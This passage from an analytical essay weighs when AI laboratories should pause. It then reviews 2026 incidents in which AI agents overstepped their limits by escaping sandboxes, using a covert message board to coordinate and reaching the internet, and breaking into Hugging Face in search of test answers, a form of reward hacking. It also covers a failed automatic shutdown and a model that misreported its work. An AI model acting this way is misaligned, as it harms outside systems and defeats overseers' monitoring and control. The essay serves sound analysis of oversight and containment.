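- The laboratory has 18 + 12 = 30 months.
- The promises are therefore impossible to keep if safety research is less than 17.2/30 = 0.57 times as productive as the central figure.

No policy can keep both promises if productivity is below 0.57 times the central figure. Productivity above that limit does not guarantee success, because a laboratory that used all its computing power for safety would never develop anything. Gan's practical policy, described earlier, puts safety research first (here for 12 months) and then follows the original path a year late. It keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the central figure. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't know whether any policy would work.

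The 8 percent chance of catastrophe given earlier for this policy, against 75 percent at full speed, assumes that the productivity of safety research is exactly 0.69 times the central figure. The chance is 2 percent at the central figure. A regulator who thinks productivity might be only half the central figure cannot honestly make both promises.

The 75 percent, the 18 months and the rival's one-year lag are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Gan derived the central productivity figure from the group's view that strict regulation would cut the risk to 40 percent, and had to assume that such regulation works like a 12-month pause. Other forecasters put the risk much lower, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. Lowering the overall risk and the ceiling in the same proportion leaves the 0.57 and 0.69 unchanged, because they depend on how far the hazard must fall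 and how fast research can reduce it. Evidence about that speed would therefore help a regulator more than another estimate of the overall risk.

### Whether to pause early or late

A laboratory that can afford only one long pause has to choose when to take it. In Gan's model, if the laboratory afterwards resumes the path it would have followed, one more month of pausing reduces the total hazard by

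(knowledge gained in the month × hazard still ahead) − hazard of operating the current model

At the start, with the usual amount of safety research, this figure is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. It is positive because the early model poses little danger and almost all the danger that knowledge could prevent is still ahead. By month 16 of a full-speed run, the figure is negative because the current model is already dangerous and little remains to protect.

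But stronger models may make safety research more productive, and lessons from a weak model may not apply to a strong one. Gan compares four cases with a 12-month pause, and in each the starting risk at full speed is 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still helps at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
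|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting to pause makes a noticeable difference only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades, and even then the gain is about 3 percentage points. A late pause can't undo an earlier breach of the ceiling. In the last case, with a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, the pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause would produce too little knowledge, and a later one would come after the breach.

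Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is more favourable to a late pause. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

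He and Gan agree that a later pause can be worth more if stronger models help with safety research. But a later pause also requires a finished, undeployed system to be fairly safe to keep, and in Gan's scenario it isn't. At the end of a full-speed run, operating the model creates a hazard of about 0.6 a month, or a 45 percent chance of catastrophe during a one-month pause. If good containment removed most of that danger, the late pause would look much better. The laboratory therefore needs to know how dangerous its system is both before and after release.

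Bostrom also counts only the interests of people who already exist. Suppose they have an average of 40 years left, and a good superintelligence would extend this to 1,000. Launching it at once then gives them a longer expected life than never launching it, unless the chance of catastrophe is above 96 percent. Waiting also looks bad on this view, because people die in the meantime. Someone who gives weight to future generations would reach a different answer, since extinction would prevent all their lives and a delay of a few years would not. In an introduction to an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that the paper leaves out important considerations, including how to minimise existential risk.

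Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he is one of the existing people acceleration is supposed to benefit, and he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. The comparison with surgery also leaves out who decides. A patient can consent to a risky operation, but a laboratory that launched a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone.

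Both authors consider the danger that chips will pile up during a pause and make progress very fast afterwards. In Gan's model, faster progress can lower the risk, because the laboratory spends less time at each dangerous level. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by nearly 5 percentage points, though one that starts after about month 13 raises it. But Gan assumes that an advance is equally dangerous however quickly it happens. If rushed advances are more dangerous, an early pause could also raise the risk.

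### One laboratory's restraint and a common rule

A fixed deadline leaves out how rivals respond to a pause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes these responses by having three laboratories compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe.

Each laboratory slows down only if another month of delay reduces the total hazard by enough. A rule that bound all three and served their joint interests would accept the month for a reduction of 0.25 percent, which is simply the monthly discount rate. With N laboratories and a discount rate d, a racing laboratory requires

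N × d + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the laboratories stand to gain. With three laboratories, this comes to 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent. The first term is large because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds. The second is larger still because a laboratory that delays by a month gives its rivals a better chance of winning the prize.

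| | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows to 0.06% | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

In the model, when one of the three laboratories almost stops, its rivals slow down too, but only partly. The risk falls by 18 percentage points, about a quarter of the drop if all three followed the same rule. Restraint by one laboratory therefore helps, and the results suggest that the laboratory should use it to help bring about a common rule.

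However, Gan assumed the strength of the competition, choosing κ so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, so there is much less to gain.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but doesn't limit speed. If audits led every laboratory to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the laboratories would race harder, spending all the rest on capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. If they also followed a common rule, the risk would fall to 4 percent.

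### Proposals for joint limits

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development to give safety research time to catch up. The heads of several competing companies soon expressed support. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists then signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. The request is modest, since nobody can enforce a joint limit without a way to check what laboratories are doing.

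Critics say that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. This objection is hard to dismiss because, in the racing models, fewer competitors means less racing. In Gan's calculations, the risk is 53 percent with two laboratories and 81 percent with four. A policy could therefore both make the world safer and entrench the leading companies. Gan describes an alternative in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once, so that nobody can get ahead or gain by rushing. But real laboratories would be tempted to withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

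OpenAI made a more specific proposal on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind.

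The company suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower scores are better. Perplexity is easy to calculate, and a regulator could compare laboratories by testing their models on the same text. But it doesn't measure danger, because two models with the same score could differ greatly in what they do with tools or how readily they break rules. OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the real concern but harder to quantify.

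Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) calls it absurd that the head of one of the largest AI companies complains about the speed of AI as though somebody else were responsible.

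Landymore's jibe is not quite fair to a company that would slow down if others did, since its position could be consistent. In the example with a prize of 30, a laboratory that wants everyone to halt should still race if it expects its rival to race. But a laboratory that only wanted to look responsible could publish the same statement. Outsiders could tell the two apart if the company named a threshold, let inspectors see its internal models, and agreed to a penalty for crossing the threshold that would take effect once its main competitors had signed too.

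## Training runs paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their own work in the summer and autumn of 2026, when no agreement required their competitors to do the same. Readers can use the companies' published accounts to compare these decisions with the rules, though a decision can fit a rule that nobody at the company had in mind. In another case, OpenAI's staff responded to an alarm by continuing their work.

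### An evaluation that staff let run

In May and June, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release and tested its models on difficult hacking tasks. Each copy of a model worked as an agent, pursuing a task over many steps inside a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer. Most agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how some got around both restrictions and turned an internal software service into a shared message board.

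An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. On-call staff decided they did not need to halt the evaluation. A week later the agents' activity knocked out the software service. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed.

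By July 8 the agents were back on the internet. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to their test. They ran code on 41 of its servers. OpenAI began halting the evaluations on July 19, after another alert.

A fair judgment of the June decision depends on what people knew or could have known at the time, not on what happened in July. On June 27 the responders knew that agents were using a channel nobody had given them and were moving through a network. Somebody at OpenAI also knew about the unauthorised internet access in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the message board existed. The company could have known that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any of its models.

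Other facts came out only in the investigation. The unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. During one training run, agents had increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment and had sometimes earned rewards for it. OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That result makes the monitors look a little better than they are, because the company had improved them using what it learned from the same incident.

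OpenAI seems unsure how harshly to judge the decision. In its technical report, which Axios quotes, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a summary published the same day, it changed "could" to "should". An outsider can't say how alarming this alert ought to have looked without knowing how many similar ones were false alarms.

But staff had reason to halt the evaluation regardless of what the agents did next. A laboratory can run an evaluation again, so pausing it for a few hours loses very little. By the earlier calculation for OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff should have let the evaluation continue only if they were almost certain that the alert was harmless. A pause would also have given them time to ask other teams, one of which already had part of the answer.

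The July repair had a different weakness. The security team fixed the service, but nobody involved understood what the agents' behaviour meant, which was the more important question, so the evaluations restarted with the same agents and incentives.

After July 19, OpenAI responded much more broadly, pausing work in its research clusters wherever its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a restricted way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item. It also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, but kept its products running.

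Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was still going on. A spokesperson promised a technical report after the company finished a review with external advisers. OpenAI published the report on August 26, and METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published their own investigation the same day.

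### OpenAI's summer slowdown

A second reason to slow down arose on August 7, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model not involved in the break-in, had Critical hacking abilities.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, and whatever behavior earns a high score is strengthened. This can teach a model to cheat if cheating scores well, as happened in the run behind the July incident. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and safety research had priority in moving to the new, more secure environments.

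thezvi quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling the journalist Alex Heath that the unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". thezvi concluded that either the problem went beyond the models that had seen the message board, or OpenAI had not rolled back the others. The first possibility would be more worrying because quarantining one model would not solve it. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company was also shifting resources towards safety.

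OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. The only figure it published was for monitoring, which adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers. Unlike a two-week delay, this extra computing continues for as long as the monitoring does.

OpenAI paused mostly to make repairs, and the worked example can cover this case too. Suppose repairs would lower p, the chance that the system is bad, from 15 to 10 percent. A pause for repairs alone, which loses the usual 5 units, is then worth 45. Continuing at once is worth 25, a pause for only the second test is worth 51, and a pause for both is worth 59. Lowering p by just over one percentage point is enough to make up for the lost 5 units, so someone can support a repair pause without expecting any test result to change their mind.

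OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, once the new safety and security requirements were in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had Critical abilities. In tests by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

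OpenAI restarted a run for future versions of Astra four days before confirming that Astra was dangerous. The confirmation did not change the company's precautions, because it had been applying the stricter ones since August 7. A finding that Astra fell short of the threshold could have saved the company some money. The decision to restart depended on evidence about the security of the training environment and the behaviour of the models in it.

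The behavioural results were encouraging. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation, with tempting but off-limits targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had played a smaller part in the break-in, went for these targets in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about and had trained Astra to respect restrictions. A model that recognised the trap would also have scored perfectly. A few weeks later, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, made the general point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily fix the cause.

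The slowdown fits a precautionary principle with a low standard of evidence and a mild remedy. OpenAI could not rule out a danger, so it delayed some work and moved the rest somewhere safer. The slowdown also fits the reasoning behind quasi-option value, since the company kept its models and could resume once it knew more. Plain maximin would have required OpenAI to abandon the runs.

Critics doubted that the slowdown would last or be enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* called commercial pressure the real test of the company's framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) warned that a temporary pause might not be enough, and quoted Dan Shipper, head of Every, who said researchers had found the problem "more long-term and widespread than they initially thought". OpenAI answered at a briefing that its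 new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, also spoke there of an urgent need to prepare for similar development outside the company, which is a reason to improve safeguards quickly but also the usual argument against a long pause.

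The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* asked whether the improvements could prevent another such incident, and the answer came in about a month.

### A September escape and a failed shutdown

On September 20, an OpenAI research model in a restricted training environment contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone halted it by hand.

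Detection had improved greatly since July, when agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to halt the evaluations. But an alert is useful only if it leads to a halt. An escape to the internet was presumably serious enough to come under the 30-minute rule, in which case the run continued for about two hours after staff should have paused it. Anyone who trusted the automatic shutdown would have had no reason to act until they noticed that it had failed. A stopping rule therefore needs someone to check that the process has halted.

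The incident did little harm, and OpenAI rated it less severe than earlier ones, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. The company still announced a pause on September 25 that covered training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. ChatGPT and the service other companies use to build on OpenAI's models kept running.

OpenAI paused the research programme but permanently abandoned the run that had escaped. It planned a new run with additional alignment training.

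That combination makes sense if the fault was in the weights. A checkpoint preserves what a model has learned, including bad behavior, so resuming from one would have kept the problem. Suppose the escape raised p, the chance that this model is bad, to 40 percent. Pausing and following the second test would then be worth 11. A fresh run that lost 20 units of time and computing power would be worth 80 − 500q, where q is the chance that the new system is bad. Starting again is better if q is below about 14 percent.

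Restarting would achieve little if the same training produced the same behaviour. 北京商报 reports that the abandoned run had already penalised this kind of escape, which suggests that a penalty alone was not enough. The value of the new run therefore depends on the additional alignment training, and OpenAI could not know how well that would work until it had trained the model.

During the broader pause, OpenAI did not know how many other ways out of the training environment existed. It had said it would resume after checking its repairs and completing more red-teaming, in which friendly attackers look for weaknesses before real ones do. It used its own AI agents for the red-teaming, with a large amount of computing power. After the July incident, it had kept a few connections between the training environment and the outside world for services such as logging and identity checks. The agents found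 weaknesses in almost all of these services, each allowing limited internet access, according to another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026).

This is probably the clearest case in 2026 of a test that changed a decision. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with internet access cut off, whereas it could have closed the September gap and carried on if it had found nothing else. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, OpenAI said that training its most advanced models offline was the responsible course given the present state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. It had also patched the flaws it found and told the suppliers. Reuters reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that one flaw was in widely used software, so some of what OpenAI learned was useful to people outside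 the company.

Offline training is a compromise between pausing and continuing as before. In the earlier example, where training continues before a test, suppose that cutting off the internet lowers a bad system's chance of doing harm during the next stage from 10 to 2 percent. Continuing offline is then worth 13 and pausing 11 to the reviewer who puts p at 40 percent. For the reviewer who puts it at 15 percent, the values are 55 and 51. Good containment can lead both reviewers to continue training even if they still disagree about the model.

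The 2 percent figure is the weak point, because OpenAI had also trusted its earlier sandboxes, and a search by its own agents would miss any weakness they couldn't detect. The company said more temporary pauses were possible, which seems realistic given that there had already been two in three months.

### Anthropic's partial pause

Anthropic became alarmed after it reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached real systems. 北京商报 reports that two of the affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them. The rate was low, at about one incident in 47,000 runs, but a laboratory that ran a million such tests a year would still expect about 21 incidents. Axios reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions in its own tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, most of them by Claude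 Mythos 5.

Anthropic didn't know whether the failures came from the models or the tests, and both could have been at fault. It had deliberately switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking, and in one case an outside tester had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. A badly configured test is easier to fix than a model that takes advantage of one.

Mills and Sabin reported that Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks and tools that a model practises with. Other training continued. By the start of September, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending manual review or better monitoring.

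The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime. It gave no figure for what this cost. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. Written criteria make it harder to declare the work finished because people are impatient to get back.

Pausing only the riskier environments fits the advice to judge the danger of the next stage separately from that of the finished system. It also fits Steel's efficiency condition better than halting all training would, since it gives up less. It's harder to say whether it meets his safety target, because the company has to know which environments are risky, and the incidents occurred in tests that people thought were safely closed off.

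The pause was awkward for Anthropic, which had said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, the company disclosed that it had paused some training itself. It told Axios that it had wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

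The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. Anthropic had said that no pause was needed as long as its guardrails were followed, and the incidents happened where some of those guardrails were missing. But the earlier statement would have led most readers to think that only OpenAI had a reason to slow down. When Anthropic made it, the company had known about its own incidents for weeks, and the pause may still have been in effect. Outsiders who want to compare how companies respond to alarms need to hear about a pause when it starts.

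### A release that OpenAI shelved

At the end of September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had not met OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The concerns included whether the model stayed within its authorised tasks and accurately reported what it had done.

This decision was different because the model was already finished. Halting a release prevents harm from public use, but not from use inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, treats internal use as a separate stage that needs its own alignment tests and close monitoring. A company can also limit access to a model it runs on its own computers, or withdraw it, but it can't undo harm already done or easily take the model away from customers who have come to rely on it.

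Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also gave up fairly little benefit, much less than abandoning the whole line of research would have. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited about a month longer for a better model.

Of the rules discussed so far, robust satisficing may be the closest match to OpenAI's decision. The company had a minimum standard and the model didn't meet it, so there was no need to weigh the benefits against the shortfall. The decision also resembles a stopping rule written in advance, since the standard existed before the result. It doesn't fit the usual case for pausing to gather information, because OpenAI already had test results it was willing to act on.

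Most of the experts quoted by the Science Media Centre welcomed the decision, but they disagreed about what should follow. Barez said such choices should not rest only on a company's voluntary process and called for independent oversight. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield argued that slowing down "isn't the point" and that governments should set enforceable limits. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, wanted slower deployment while research continued, and found the debate peculiar because nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

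The comparison with brakes works well for deciding whether to release a model with a known fault, but less well for deciding whether to train one. Engineers can measure how often brakes fail, and everyone agrees on what brakes are for, but Baronchelli himself noted that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. He also warned that tests of one agent cannot always predict how a group will behave, a serious limitation after an incident in which agents pooled their discoveries.

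### Containment and long-run value

The companies' conditions for going ahead show what kind of doubt each decision was meant to resolve.

| Decision | What the company wanted first | What this mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer slowdown | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence of aligned behaviour | Containment and near-term behaviour |
| OpenAI's September pause | Repairs, more red-teaming and no internet access | Containment |
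| Anthropic's partial pause | Real-time monitoring, stronger sandboxes and manual reviews | Containment |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment test results that met the company's standard | Near-term behaviour |

Containment makes the next stage of training safer, but it provides little evidence about the finished system, which will have to leave the sandbox to be useful. A model may stay in a secure environment for a month because it wouldn't leave even if it could, or because it has found no way out. Even if OpenAI's offline training works perfectly, the reviewers' estimates of p might hardly change.

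Evidence about behaviour bears on p more directly. OpenAI learned that training could reward cheating and that agents would adopt goals from one another, and it changed its training in response. Those faults might become more serious in more capable systems, so correcting them could matter for a long time. But behaviour also depends on the set-up. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack the systems around it could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. Some agents in July saw what the others were doing and refused to take part, and a short test that included only those agents would have been reassuring.

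None of the published conditions concerned q, the chance that the apparently good world really is good. A company could have met them all while building a system that would make people worse off in a century, for instance by leaving them few important decisions to make. OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, which makes long-run value a goal rather than a reason to reconsider the project. It was reasonable for security engineers to leave the question alone, since two weeks of work on sandboxes could not have answered it.

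The incidents provide some indirect evidence about the long run, because whether a powerful technology turns out well depends partly on whether people notice trouble and can still halt it. In June, staff saw a warning and let the evaluation run. In September, the monitors worked but the automatic shutdown failed. This was a real improvement within three months, under more pressure from the public and governments, but a leading company still could not reliably halt a single training run on its own software and hardware. A system that millions of people depended on would be much harder to halt.

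Both companies paused parts of their work, but Axios noted in August that neither was stopping. Barez thought there was real momentum for a slowdown, and that the difficulty now was deciding what to do during a pause and how to coordinate it. In the 2026 pauses, it was fairly clear what to do because engineers knew which sandboxes to repair and which monitors to install. Nobody has a comparable list of tasks for finding out whether the world those systems might create would be good.
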